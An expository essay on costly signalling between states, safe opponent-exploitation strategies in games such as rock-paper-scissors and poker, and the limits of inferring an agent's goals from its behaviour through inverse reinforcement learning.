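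In a single deal, a partner that burns 3 in front of the observer still gains 2 by cheating. Burning the money can reveal what kind of partner it is, but does not change its incentives. If it instead deposits 3 with a third party, which will keep the money if the partner cheats, then cheating is worth 2 and honouring the deal is still worth 3, so even an opportunist would honour it. An honest partner loses nothing by making the deposit. The observer must be able to rely on the third party, however.

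Tying hands is riskier between states. Suppose a state would lose 1 by backing down and 3 by fighting, so it would back down if a rival challenged it. If its leader makes a public vow that adds 4 to the loss from backing down, the state would rather fight. A rival that understands this may stay away, but one that challenges anyway gets a war instead of a retreat. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying hands makes war more likely. They also never bluff by sending either kind of signal and then backing down.

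It is less clear how much audience costs have mattered in practice. The historian Marc Trachtenberg examined a dozen crises between great powers and found little evidence that they played a crucial role in any of them.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that Fearon's two kinds of cost differ in two ways. The agent incurs one now and the other later, and only one depends on whether the agent follows through. Treating these two differences separately gives four kinds of cost.

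| | Same cost whether or not the agent follows through | Cost depends on whether it follows through |
|---|---|---|
| Agent pays now | Sunk costs | Reducible costs |
| Agent pays later | Instalment costs | Tied hands |

If a state builds a military base in an ally's territory, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an instalment cost. The upkeep may eventually exceed the construction cost, but a sceptical observer will discount it because the state might close the base.

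A reducible cost is one that the agent can recover by keeping its word. Suppose a partner's payoff of 3 for honouring is what remains after spending 2.5 on materials. If it buys them before the observer decides, its payoff for honouring is still 3, but its payoff for cheating falls from 5 to 2.5 because it has paid for materials it won't use. Buying early therefore works like the deposit but needs no third party, provided the partner can't resell the materials.

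Quek uses reducible costs to explain a puzzle that Jervis raised. Some of President Kennedy's moves in the 1961 Berlin crisis took few resources and did little for the American military position, so the Soviet government had reason to discount them. But they included plans for fallout shelters, which are of little use unless there is a war. In the Cuban missile crisis a year later, Kennedy evacuated military families from the base at Guantanamo. Shortly before the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to propose a settlement, he received a report that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. At about the same time, he also learned that American forces had gone on high alert and that an American journalist had told Soviet agents an attack on Cuba was close. We therefore can't tell from this episode how much the hospital report mattered by itself.

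### What leaders and intelligence services look at

All of these models assume that the observer pays attention to costs. Yarhi-Milo's *Knowing the Adversary* tests this on British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and American views of the Soviet Union during the Carter and Reagan presidencies. One theory she tested predicts that observers rely on costly actions, such as withdrawing from a foreign war. Another predicts that they rely on changes in military strength. Her own predicts that leaders and intelligence services select different evidence, and that leaders give extra weight to whatever is vivid and personal. For the related article, she drew on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, as well as interviews with former officials.

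Global Policy's *Book Review* recounts that intelligence services concentrated on military capabilities, which they could count and track, but leaders seldom used these figures to judge intentions. By the late 1930s Germany had remilitarised the Rhineland, annexed Austria and threatened Czechoslovakia. British decision-makers who already distrusted Germany gave these acts more weight, while others dismissed them. All the decision-makers in the study relied heavily on private assurances and their own impressions of German leaders.

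The two presidents changed their minds in opposite directions. Carter's view of the Soviet Union hardened when it invaded Afghanistan, which he also took as a rejection of his personal request to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to stop intervening abroad. Officials in his administration set aside intelligence estimates of Soviet weapons because they thought such estimates were of little use for political questions. Reagan's view softened most after repeated friendly meetings with his Soviet counterparts.

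A leader risks little by giving a private assurance, and a hostile leader has as much reason to give one as a friendly leader does. Suppose a friendly leader seems sincere in 9 meetings out of 10, and a hostile leader who is a practised liar seems sincere in 8 out of 10. Seeming sincere then multiplies the odds that the leader is friendly by only about 1.1. Leaders who treat a good meeting as strong evidence must believe they can detect lies much better than this.

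The archives show which evidence officials discussed and cited, but an official may cite a meeting to justify a conclusion they had already reached. Yarhi-Milo did not ask whether the leaders' assessments were correct. The cases also do not show that leaders ignored costs, since the invasion that changed Carter's mind was very costly. The summary of Yarhi-Milo's article reports strong support for her theory and mixed support for the other two.

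### Experiments on costly signals

In an experiment, researchers can vary the cost of a signal while keeping everything else the same. Quek recruited 1,707 American adults online in December 2017. They all read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a piece of territory. Each person read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from "costless" to "extremely costly". They then rated, from 0 to 6, how likely X was to carry out its threat. The table gives the average ratings.

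| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High sunk, tied-hands and reducible costs made the threat more credible than a costless threat. The difference for high instalment costs could be due to chance. A low cost made the threat more credible only if X could recover the cost by carrying out the threat. Fearon had suggested that a half-hearted signal might reveal weak resolve. The ratings in the first three rows fit this, as they are slightly lower for a cost of 2 than for a cost of 0, but these differences could also be due to chance.

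Ratings are safer to compare within a row than between rows. The threats in the first column all carry no cost, yet their ratings range from 3.11 to 4.45. Differences in wording must account for much of this range, which is larger than the effect of a high tied-hands cost (0.46).

The results for low costs don't contradict Spence's condition. Participants did not know how much X valued Z's withdrawal, and if X valued it highly, X might have paid 2 to bluff even if it was unresolved. An earlier experiment by Quek (2016) is harder to reconcile with the theory. People played a signalling game for money in which the only separating equilibrium was for resolved players to pay 2 and the others to pay nothing. Resolved players did pay more often, so the payment carried information. But players who saw a payment were no more likely to back down than those who received a free threat.

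*Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) reports a survey experiment with decision-makers from the Knesset, the Israeli parliament. Both sunk costs and tied hands affected how resolved a country seemed to both politicians and the public. However, politicians differed in how much they believed the signals, and their general outlook on foreign policy explained these differences better than their military or political experience did.

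In both surveys, the researchers described the situation to participants and asked only for their opinion. The survey respondents responded to the cost, but participants in the 2016 game, who had to act on their beliefs, did not. A person may find a threat somewhat more credible without changing what they do, for example if their estimate of the chance that it will be carried out rises from 0.40 to 0.55 but they would give way only above 0.67.

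### The same signal to different observers

Signals meant to reassure may be harder to make credible than threats. In a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans, Kim (*Quick on the Draw*, 2022) found that respondents took the mobilisation of a small part of an army as credible evidence of hostility, but did not see the withdrawal of even a large part as conciliatory.

Kim calls this a negativity bias, but an unbiased observer could respond the same way. Suppose 30 per cent of hostile states mobilise in a given year and only 3 per cent of benign ones do. Mobilisation then multiplies the odds that a state is hostile by 10. If 30 per cent of benign states withdraw troops and 20 per cent of hostile ones do so to save money, a withdrawal multiplies the odds that a state is benign by only 1.5. To show that people are biased, a researcher would need to know these proportions, or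 at least what the participants believe them to be.

In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) tested whether signals of reassurance work equally well on everyone. They ran two survey experiments with members of the American public about the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. The signals changed views most among people who needed reassurance least, which widened disagreement. Kertzer and colleagues conclude that a sender needs to know something about the recipient's outlook for a signal to succeed.

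If observers see in a costly signal only what they already believed, it is unclear whether its cost makes it more informative. But disagreement can widen even when everyone applies Bayes' rule correctly. Suppose a hawk thinks a state has a 10 per cent chance of being benign, and a dove thinks the chance is 50 per cent. Both agree that benign states are four times as likely as hostile ones to make a certain concession. After seeing it, the hawk's estimate rises to 31 per cent and the dove's to 80 per cent. The gap has grown from 40 to 49 percentage points, although each has multiplied their odds by 4. After three independent concessions of this kind, their estimates would be 88 and 98 per cent.

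It is more serious if they disagree about how much the state gave up by making the concession. The hawk may think that the state is short of money and would have cut its army anyway, so benign states are only 1.25 times as likely as hostile ones to make the concession. Three concessions would then move the hawk from 10 to 18 per cent. The hawk would still be applying Bayes' rule correctly, and may even be right. Yarhi-Milo argues that some leaders do not revise their beliefs at all, even when the other side makes a real sacrifice to send a signal that contradicts them. One test for such bias is whether observers who start with the same beliefs and the same uncertainty respond differently to the same signal.

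The separation condition still holds despite these objections, because it concerns what each type can do without losing more than it gains. Quek's 2016 experiment supports this condition, since resolved players paid for the signal more often. The experiments also support the weaker claim that observers usually find a threat more credible when it involves a large sacrifice, but not the assumption that every observer will read a given sacrifice in the same way.

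A state that wants to reassure the hawk should therefore choose an act that the hawk's explanation doesn't cover. If the hawk attributes every troop cut to a lack of money, the state could let foreign inspectors into its bases. Inspections save no money, and they would do far more harm to a state that was preparing an attack than to one that wasn't.

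## Acting well without identifying the agent

An observer can misidentify an agent because the agent's true strategy is missing from the observer's list of types, because an opportunist planted a trace, or because the observer misjudged what the agent gave up to send a signal. These errors don't matter if the observer has a response that does well against every type. The observer can use that response at the first meeting, before there is any record, and the agent gains nothing by disguising itself.

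### Maximin

To choose by maximin, the observer finds the lowest expected payoff each of its strategies could bring and picks the strategy for which that payoff is highest. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. A player who always plays paper could lose every round, because the opponent may always play scissors. A player who chooses among the three actions at random with equal probability has an expected payoff of 0 against any opponent. This is the maximin strategy, because every other strategy loses on average to some opponent.

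Rock-paper-scissors is a two-player zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is always the other's loss. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, set out John von Neumann's minimax theorem for such games:

max over own strategies [min over opponent's strategies of own payoff] = min over opponent's strategies [max over own strategies of own payoff]

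The left side is the highest expected payoff a player can guarantee, and the right side is the lowest to which an opponent can limit that player. The two are equal, and this shared payoff is the value of the game, which is 0 in rock-paper-scissors. A strategy's exploitability is how far its worst expected payoff falls below this value. It is 0 for playing each move with equal probability and 1 for always playing paper.

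The theorem supports a simple argument for maximin, from the Alignment Forum post *why you should minimax in two player zero sum games*. If the observer thinks its opponent is rational and correctly predicts the observer's strategy, the observer cannot expect more than the value of the game from any strategy. Maximin guarantees at least that much, so the observer cannot expect to do better with another strategy. The argument does not apply to games that have more than two players or are not zero-sum.

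Maximin has worked very well in poker. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) points out that the programs that surpassed the best human players over the last decade relied on its guarantee. One of them, Libratus, beat top professionals at two-player, no-limit Texas hold'em. That game has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, far too many to solve exactly, so developers group similar hands and bets and solve the smaller game that results.

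However, a maximin player may gain nothing from a weak opponent. Against someone who always plays rock, choosing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability scores 0 on average, while always choosing paper would score 1 a round.

### Regret minimisation

Over many rounds, an observer can profit from a weak opponent without a theory of who it is. Its regret is the amount by which the best single action would have outperformed it against the moves the opponent actually made. The multiplicative-weights algorithm keeps regret low. It gives every action a weight of 1 at first and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their weights. After each round, it updates them all:

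new weight of a = old weight of a × exp(λ × payoff a would have earned)

The learning rate λ is a positive number that sets how fast the weights change. The weights again follow the softmax rule, applied to the total that each action would have earned so far.

Suppose λ = 0.5 and the opponent plays rock. The weight of paper rises to 1.65 and that of scissors falls to 0.61, so the probability of paper rises from 0.33 to 0.51. After ten rocks in a row, it is 0.99. If the opponent then plays scissors ten times, the observer will play rock with probability 0.99.

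We can work out the most regret this algorithm can have with N actions, T rounds and payoffs between −1 and 1. The weights add up to N at the start. At the end, their sum is at least the weight of the best action, which is exp(λ × that action's total payoff). In each round, the sum grows by a factor of at most exp(λ × the observer's expected payoff + λ²/2). Putting these facts together and taking logarithms gives

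regret ≤ (ln N)/λ + λT/2

The best choice of λ is √(2 ln N / T), which makes the limit √(2T ln N). In rock-paper-scissors, the limit is 47 over 1,000 rounds and 469 over 100,000, so the limit on regret per round falls from 0.047 to 0.0047.

The limit holds whatever the opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors, there is always at least one action that would have broken even or better if played every round, so the observer expects to lose no more than 47 points over 1,000 rounds. If the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, playing paper every round would earn 250 points on average, so the observer earns at least 203 on average.

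*Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reduced the possible loss to a small constant. Its algorithm mostly plays the maximin strategy and gives a little weight to a learning rule like the one above. Whenever it estimates that maximin has done badly compared with the alternatives, it doubles that weight and restarts the learning.

With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the algorithm can lose about 1 in the first phase compared with maximin. It moves to the second phase, where it can lose 2, only after gaining about 1, and to the third, where it can lose 4, only after gaining 2 more. Its net loss therefore never exceeds about 1, and the observer can still win an amount proportional to the number of rounds if the opponent keeps playing badly.

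The result holds even if the observer sees only the payoff of the action it took, provided the maximin strategy uses every action some of the time. If the maximin strategy always takes the same action, the observer can learn about the others only by giving up its safe choice. Müller and colleagues cite a 2015 proof by Tor Lattimore that no algorithm can offer both guarantees in that case.

Regret also takes the opponent's moves as given, so it leaves out how the opponent would have reacted to different play. For example, suppose an observer plays 200 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent that plays tit for tat, cooperating first and then copying the observer's previous move. Each player gets 3 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0.

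| Observer's strategy | Total earned | Best single action against the same moves | Best single action once the opponent reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 204 | 204 | 600 |
| Always cooperate | 600 | 1,000 | 600 |

The defector has no regret, although it earned 396 fewer points than it could have. The cooperator could not have earned more by repeating any single action, yet its regret is 400. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) therefore defines policy regret, which compares the observer's total with what it would have earned from alternative actions if the agent had reacted to them. By this measure, the defector's regret is 396 and the cooperator's is 0. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) proves that either measure can be low while the other is high.

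No algorithm can keep policy regret low against every agent. For example, an agent may punish a particular first move forever, and the observer cannot find out which move until it is too late. If the agent reacts only to a limited number of recent rounds, the observer can repeat each choice long enough to see the reaction. Policy regret over T rounds then grows no faster than T^(2/3), so the average per round shrinks towards zero. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) extends the comparison from the best single action to strategies that change over time, which is a harder standard to meet.

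### Tit for tat

A player using tit for tat responds to what the agent does and doesn't need to know why. The strategy became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, which Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*. Entrants submitted programs to play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and every program played every other, itself and a program that moved at random. Tit for tat, which Anatol Rapoport submitted, won the first tournament against 13 other entries and the second in a field of 63. Axelrod credited its success to five properties: it never defects first, it retaliates, it forgives, it does not try to beat its opponent, and it is simple.

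A simple strategy helps an observer who hasn't identified the agent, because the agent can work out the observer's strategy instead. *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review of research on such games, notes that tit for tat is easy to identify and predict, so an opponent does best by cooperating with it.

Tit for tat also comes close to the maximin guarantee. A player who always defects gets at least 1 point a round. Tit for tat gets 0 when the opponent first defects, but the opponent cannot exploit it again without first cooperating while tit for tat defects, which gives tit for tat 5. So its total never falls more than 1 point below the guaranteed minimum, however long the match. In exchange for that point, it gets 3 a round with anyone willing to cooperate.

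Later work has shown that tit for tat's victories depended on the conditions. Knight and colleagues recovered the original code for the second tournament's entries and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63 per cent of the runs and an entry by Otto Borufsen won 31 per cent, so different random numbers could have produced a different winner in Axelrod's single run. The other entries also suited tit for tat. Entrants knew that it had won the first tournament, many designed their programs to cooperate with it, and the programs cooperated in 75 per cent of moves on average.

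Mistakes are a bigger problem. If two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident, they take turns retaliating, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. A second accident may restore cooperation or leave both defecting. In a very long match, they average only 2.25, however rare the accidents are. When Knight and colleagues reversed 1 per cent of moves at random, tit for tat lost its lead and finished below Borufsen's program, which came tenth. They say this test is not entirely fair, since many entrants would have allowed for mistakes if the rules had included them.

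Tit for tat also lost its lead in a tournament of 272 programs that included many newer ones. Most of the top places went to automatically trained programs, which cooperated with each other but exploited weaker opponents. Borufsen's program came 16th, the highest of the original entries. It behaves much like tit for tat but can break out of a cycle of retaliation. Every 25 moves it also checks how often the opponent has cooperated, and starts defecting if the opponent seems to be moving at random or defecting most of the time. So in a mixed field, adding a crude form of identification helped a rule that mostly does without it.

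### Between maximin and best response

An observer's belief about the agent may be useful but too uncertain to rely on. Suppose the observer believes that its opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, always playing paper would then earn an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 a round. But if the belief is wrong and the opponent always plays scissors, the observer loses 1 a round.

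The observer can compromise by playing paper with probability w and otherwise choosing equally among the three moves. It earns 0.25w on average if it is right and risks losing w if it is wrong. At w = 1/3, it earns 1/12 and risks 1/3.

*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) proposed a better way to take that risk, called the restricted Nash response. The observer imagines that the opponent must follow the believed strategy with probability p and can otherwise play as it likes, then finds the equilibrium of this modified game. In rock-paper-scissors, the answer depends on p as follows.

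| Probability p | Observer's response | Gain if the belief is right | Greatest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Each action a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Between 2/3 and 8/9 | Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Above 8/9 | Always paper | 1/4 | 1 |

If p is below 2/3, the opponent can cancel out its bias towards rock by playing less rock when it is free to choose, so the observer has nothing to exploit. In the middle row, the observer risks 1/3, the same as with the simple compromise, but earns twice as much. The compromise earns less because it plays scissors in two-ninths of rounds, and scissors loses on average to an opponent that favours rock.

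Johanson and colleagues prove that, in general, a restricted Nash response earns the most against the believed strategy of any strategy that is no more exploitable. The free part of the opponent always minimises the observer's payoff, so the observer's payoff in the modified game is p times its payoff against the believed strategy plus (1 − p) times its worst-case payoff. If another strategy earned more against the believed strategy and no less in the worst case, it would earn more in the modified game, and the original would not have been an equilibrium strategy.

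The last step in the table triples the risk, from 1/3 to 1, but raises the gain only from 1/6 to 1/4. Johanson and colleagues found a similar pattern in poker, where accepting slightly lower winnings made a strategy much less exploitable.

They tested their method on poker programs of the time, measuring winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand. A near-equilibrium program won 93 from A60, a weak program they had built earlier. A best response to a model of A60 won 2,170 from it but lost between 305 and 701 to each of the other programs. A restricted Nash response won 582 from A60 and never lost more than 45 to any other program. The models typically came from 5 million hands against a simple test player, far more than anyone would have for a stranger. Still, a player that switched between four restricted responses won more from two unfamiliar programs than the near-equilibrium program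 did, while one that switched between best responses did poorly.

Johanson and Bowling later refined the method in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* by setting p separately for each decision, so that the observer can trust its model more where it has more data. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) applies restricted responses to games too large to solve in full.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

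A restricted Nash response can leave the observer worse off than a maximin strategy would. In *Safe opponent exploitation*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2012) found ways to exploit an opponent while keeping the overall expected payoff at or above the value of the game. They had earlier conjectured that this was impossible.

As Jeary and Turrini explain, the method depends on gifts. The opponent gives a gift when it plays a strategy that is not a best response to one of the observer's equilibrium strategies. An observer that plays this equilibrium strategy then expects more than the value of the game, and it can afford to risk the surplus. It keeps a running budget k, which starts at 0:

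new k = old k + (expected payoff of own strategy against the opponent's move) − (value of the game)

In one version, the observer plays an equilibrium strategy until the budget k is at least the exploitability of its best response to the opponent model, then switches to that best response. It never risks more than k, so the budget cannot become negative.

Plain rock-paper-scissors has no gifts. Against a player who chooses each action with equal probability, every action has an expected payoff of 0, so even an opponent who always plays rock is making a best response. The observer may win some rounds by luck, but the budget includes only expected payoffs.

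Suppose the opponent can also fumble, and loses 1/2 when it does, whatever the observer plays. Each fumble adds 1/2 to the budget. After two fumbles the budget is 1, and the observer can risk playing paper for certain in the next round. If the opponent plays scissors, the budget falls back to 0 and the observer returns to choosing equally among rock, paper and scissors. If the opponent plays rock, the budget rises to 2. Safe exploitation therefore requires a game in which the opponent can make mistakes that reduce its payoff even against an equilibrium strategy, such as folding an unbeatable hand in poker.

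The algorithm by Müller and colleagues can exploit an opponent in plain rock-paper-scissors because it accepts a small loss at the start instead of waiting for a gift. They also guarantee how much it will win against a consistently weak opponent, which Ganzfried and Sandholm do not.

For large games, developers usually have only an approximate equilibrium, so they cannot guarantee the game's exact value. Jeary and Turrini's version replaces that value with the worst expected payoff of whatever strategy the observer starts with. Li and Huang instead let the user limit the expected loss per hand. Their program builds a restricted response to the opponent's confirmed habits, calculates the response's largest possible expected loss, and uses the response only if that loss is within the limit. If the program has misjudged the opponent, it may earn less, but its expected loss stays within the limit.

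They tested it on Leduc hold'em, a very small poker game, against 24 scripted opponents. It earned 6.2 times as much as a rule that exploited a weakness only after its winnings had confirmed it. Its strategies could lose at most 0.15 chips a hand. A simple mixture of equilibrium play and best response, built from the same observations, could lose 2.04, the same flaw as in the rock-paper-scissors compromise. The check requires a full search of the game for the opponent's best reply, so for now it works only in small games.

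### When caution rules out cooperation

Maximin works poorly in the dealing game. The worst outcome is −4 for dealing and 0 for staying out, so the observer always stays out. If 90 per cent of partners would honour the deal, the observer gives up an average of 1.4 each time, and the partners lose as well. When two states are both this cautious, the result can even be an attack that neither wanted.

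Some of the more refined methods do not help here. An observer that stays out gets 0 whatever the partner would have done, so it never receives a gift and safe exploitation never begins. Its safe strategy is also a single action that reveals nothing about the alternative, and Lattimore proved that Müller and colleagues' double guarantee is impossible in that case.

The dealing game is not zero-sum, however, so the observer has no reason to assume that the partner will do whatever hurts the observer most. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) describes a form of restricted response for such games, in which the other player follows the observer's model with some probability and otherwise does what is best for itself. Suppose that, in the observer's model, the partner honours 90 per cent of deals. In a single meeting, a self-interested partner cheats, so the observer should deal only if it thinks the probability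 that the partner follows the model is above 0.74. In repeated dealing, a patient partner does best by honouring deals, provided the observer would stop dealing after being cheated. The observer can then deal even if it has little trust in its model, as long as it thinks the partner is probably patient.

The observer can also limit its total loss instead of its loss in each deal. If it deals until the partner cheats and then stops for good, it can never lose more than 4. Even if every partner that doesn't always honour its deals cheats in the first one, starting to deal is worthwhile when the probability of a partner that always honours is above 1/6 with a discount factor of 0.9, or above 1/2 with a discount factor of 1/2. The observer doesn't need to know which kind of partner it has, because it stops dealing the first time the partner cheats.

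Accidents lower the payoff from this rule, as they do for tit for tat. Suppose a well-meaning partner fails to deliver 5 per cent of the time. On average, the first failure comes at the 20th deal, so the observer earns 19 × 2 − 4 = 34, ignoring discounting. If it forgives one failure, it earns 68 on average, but an opportunist can take 8 from it instead of 4. How many failures the observer should forgive depends on how common opportunists are, so it again needs some idea of whom it is likely to meet.

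The observer can avoid even this question if it can change the terms. If the partner has to leave a large enough deposit with a reliable third party, even an opportunist has a reason to honour the deal. If the deposit is 4 and goes to the observer when the partner cheats, the observer also ends up with 0 instead of −4 in that case. The observer then does at least as well by dealing as by staying out, whatever the partner does.

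## Can behaviour reveal what an agent wants?

A deposit makes a partner's character unimportant only if it exceeds what the partner could gain by cheating. An observer that doesn't know this gain has to estimate it, and the obvious evidence is the partner's own behaviour. Computer scientists call inferring payoffs from behaviour "inverse reinforcement learning", because it reverses reinforcement learning, which searches for the behaviour that earns the highest payoff. How much an observer can infer depends on how it assumes the agent makes choices and on whether it can change the agent's conditions.

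### Many payoffs fit one behaviour

Suppose a patient partner, with a discount factor of 0.8, honours every deal. Let h be its payoff from honouring, c its payoff from cheating, and o its income in each period after the observer has dropped it. Averaged over time with discounting, honouring forever is worth h a period, and cheating at once is worth 0.2c + 0.8o. If the observer assumes that the partner does what is best for it, the honoured deals show only that

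h ≥ 0.2c + 0.8o

The payoffs used so far (3, 5 and 1) fit, because 3 is more than 1.8. But 3, 10 and 1 also fit, and so do 0, 0 and 0. A partner that gets the same payoff whatever it does has no reason to prefer one action over another, so a constant payoff is consistent with any record.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, identified all the payoffs under which a given behaviour is optimal. These always include payoffs that are the same in every situation, so they needed another rule to choose among them. They looked for payoffs under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin, and added a penalty for large payoffs. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, a heavier penalty produces a simpler answer, in which only a few situations have a nonzero payoff.

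In the example, suppose all three payoffs must lie between −1 and 1. The margin in favour of honouring is largest when h is 1 and both c and o are −1, so the observer would conclude that the partner hates cheating. With a penalty of 0.5 for each unit of payoff, positive or negative, c becomes 0. With a penalty of 0.9, o becomes 0 too, and only a liking for honouring remains. All these answers correctly predict that the partner will honour deals on the present terms. But none includes a temptation to cheat, so an observer relying on them would see no need for a deposit.

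### Exchanging the goal and the planning method

Ng and Russell's set is already large, even though it assumes that the agent chooses optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe an agent as a goal and a planner, where the planner is whatever turns the goal into behaviour, including all the agent's biases and mistakes. Each pair in the table produces a partner that honours every deal.

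| What the partner wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Income, with payoffs of 3, 5 and 1 | It picks the plan that earns the most over time |
| Nothing | It follows a routine of honouring deals |
| To honour deals, each of which is worth 1 to it | It picks whatever pays most at once |
| To avoid honouring deals, each of which costs it 1 | It picks whatever pays least at once |
| To lose as much income as possible | It picks the plan that is worst for its goal |

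In their first theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any goal and any behaviour, some planner produces that behaviour when given that goal. The one-line proof is that a planner can ignore the goal and always produce the same actions.

The observer can test some of these pairs by changing the terms. If the partner could earn 2.6 elsewhere, the income-seeker in the first row would start to cheat, while the partner with a routine would carry on. But no change of terms can separate the first row from the last, because an agent that wants the opposite of what the income-seeker wants, and always plans for the opposite of what it wants, acts the same as the income-seeker in every situation. The same ambiguity arises under the softmax rule, where the partner that honours 12 per cent of single deals at η = 1 would do the same if cheating were worth −5, honouring −3 and η were −1.

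Paying the partner to honour rules out the reversed goal only if the observer assumes that the partner likes money.

How much this ambiguity matters depends on what the observer plans to do. Armstrong and Mindermann give their observer perfect knowledge of the agent's behaviour, so it can already forecast every action in the environment it has watched, and the ambiguity is harmless there. It is dangerous when the observer wants to act on the agent's behalf. For example, a household robot that mistook the reversed goal for the real one would work against its owner. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever such an observer does, there is some goal for which it falls short by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

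### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Several rows in the table look contrived, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer can't dismiss them by preferring the simplest explanation. They measure the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

A program that contains a goal and a planner can compute the behaviour by applying the planner to the goal, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour it explains. A pair describing an agent that wants nothing and follows a routine needs only a program for the behaviour and a few more symbols, which makes it about as simple as any pair can be. This holds even if the goal is far shorter than a list of the agent's actions, because the shortest program for producing those actions may use the goal and the planner internally. The contrived pair can include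 that whole program, with the added statement that the agent wants nothing.

Reversing a pair adds almost no complexity either, because the program needs only two more minus signs. We therefore cannot distinguish a goal from its opposite by preferring simplicity.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible pair is more complex than the contrived ones. It has to separate what people want from their mistakes and specify the size of each mistake. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and participants in another experiment disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational.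 Settling such questions adds information that the behaviour doesn't contain.

They acknowledge that this part of the argument is a conjecture. The rest depends on the programming language, since anyone could design one in which the sensible pair has the shortest description. They exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as negation, have short programs. With that restriction, the reversed goal alone shows that simplicity does not identify what an agent wants.

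### What the observer has to assume

People guess what others want all the time, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like, and that they did not learn these from observation alone. One such assumption, used in inverse planning, is that agents take fairly efficient routes to their goals. Two observers with different assumptions can watch the same agent indefinitely and still disagree about what it wants.

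Researchers most often assume softmax choice with a known, positive η, which lets them infer differences in value from how often an agent chooses each action. If an agent chooses one action nine times as often as another, the difference in value between them is (ln 9)/η, or about 2.2 at η = 1.

The method goes wrong when the agent's mistakes are systematic. Suppose a partner wants to deliver on time but always underestimates the work, and so is late nine times in ten. The observer would conclude that the partner values being late 2.2 more than being on time, and further late deliveries would make the observer more certain. Owain Evans and colleagues (2015) dealt with this by adding particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, to the model and estimating them together with the preferences. This helps only with biases the observer has thought of.

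Changing the environment removes some of the ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh (2016), who separated two reasons why a rational agent's payoffs remain unknown. The first is that adding a constant to every payoff, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, never changes which action is best, though this ambiguity is harmless for most purposes. The second is that the observer has seen the agent in too few situations, which it can resolve by watching optimal behaviour in enough different ones.

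In the dealing example, suppose the observer knows that h is 3 and that the discount factor is 0.8. If the partner honours when it could earn 1 elsewhere, cheating is worth at most 11 to it. If it still honours when it could earn 2.4 elsewhere, the limit falls to 5.4. If it cheats when it could earn 2.6, cheating must be worth more than 4.6. The observer now knows that the temptation is between 4.6 and 5.4, which is precise enough to set a deposit.

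But the observer found this range by assuming the discount factor. A less patient partner, with a discount factor of 0.7, would change its behaviour at the same point if cheating were worth only about 4.2 to it. The observer might tell these two partners apart by varying something else, such as how long it refuses to deal. This method cannot separate every goal from every planner, because the reversed pairs behave the same way in all environments.

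An observer may not need the exact payoffs, though. A deposit of 4 deters this partner whether cheating is worth 4.2 or 5.4. The remaining ambiguity matters only if it could lead the observer to a bad decision, which in a game depends on how the agent would respond to each action the observer might take.

### Payoffs from equilibrium play

Volodymyr Kuleshov and Okke Schrijvers (2015) called inferring players' payoffs from their behaviour in games "inverse game theory". In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) note that work on this problem often assumes the players are in a Nash equilibrium and uses a fixed set of observations. They consider the assumption unrealistic, partly because such equilibria can be very hard to compute, and say the observations often contain too little information.

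When equilibrium does hold, a player who randomises must be indifferent between the actions it uses, and the observer can use this to infer its payoffs. Suppose a partner gains 2 by cheating if the observer doesn't inspect the delivery and loses f if the observer does. If the observer inspects a quarter of deliveries and the partner sometimes honours the deal and sometimes cheats, then 2 × 3/4 = f × 1/4, so f is 6. The observer can't learn anything more about the partner's payoffs from how often it cheats, because in equilibrium that frequency depends on the observer's own payoffs. It is the frequency that makes the observer indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting.

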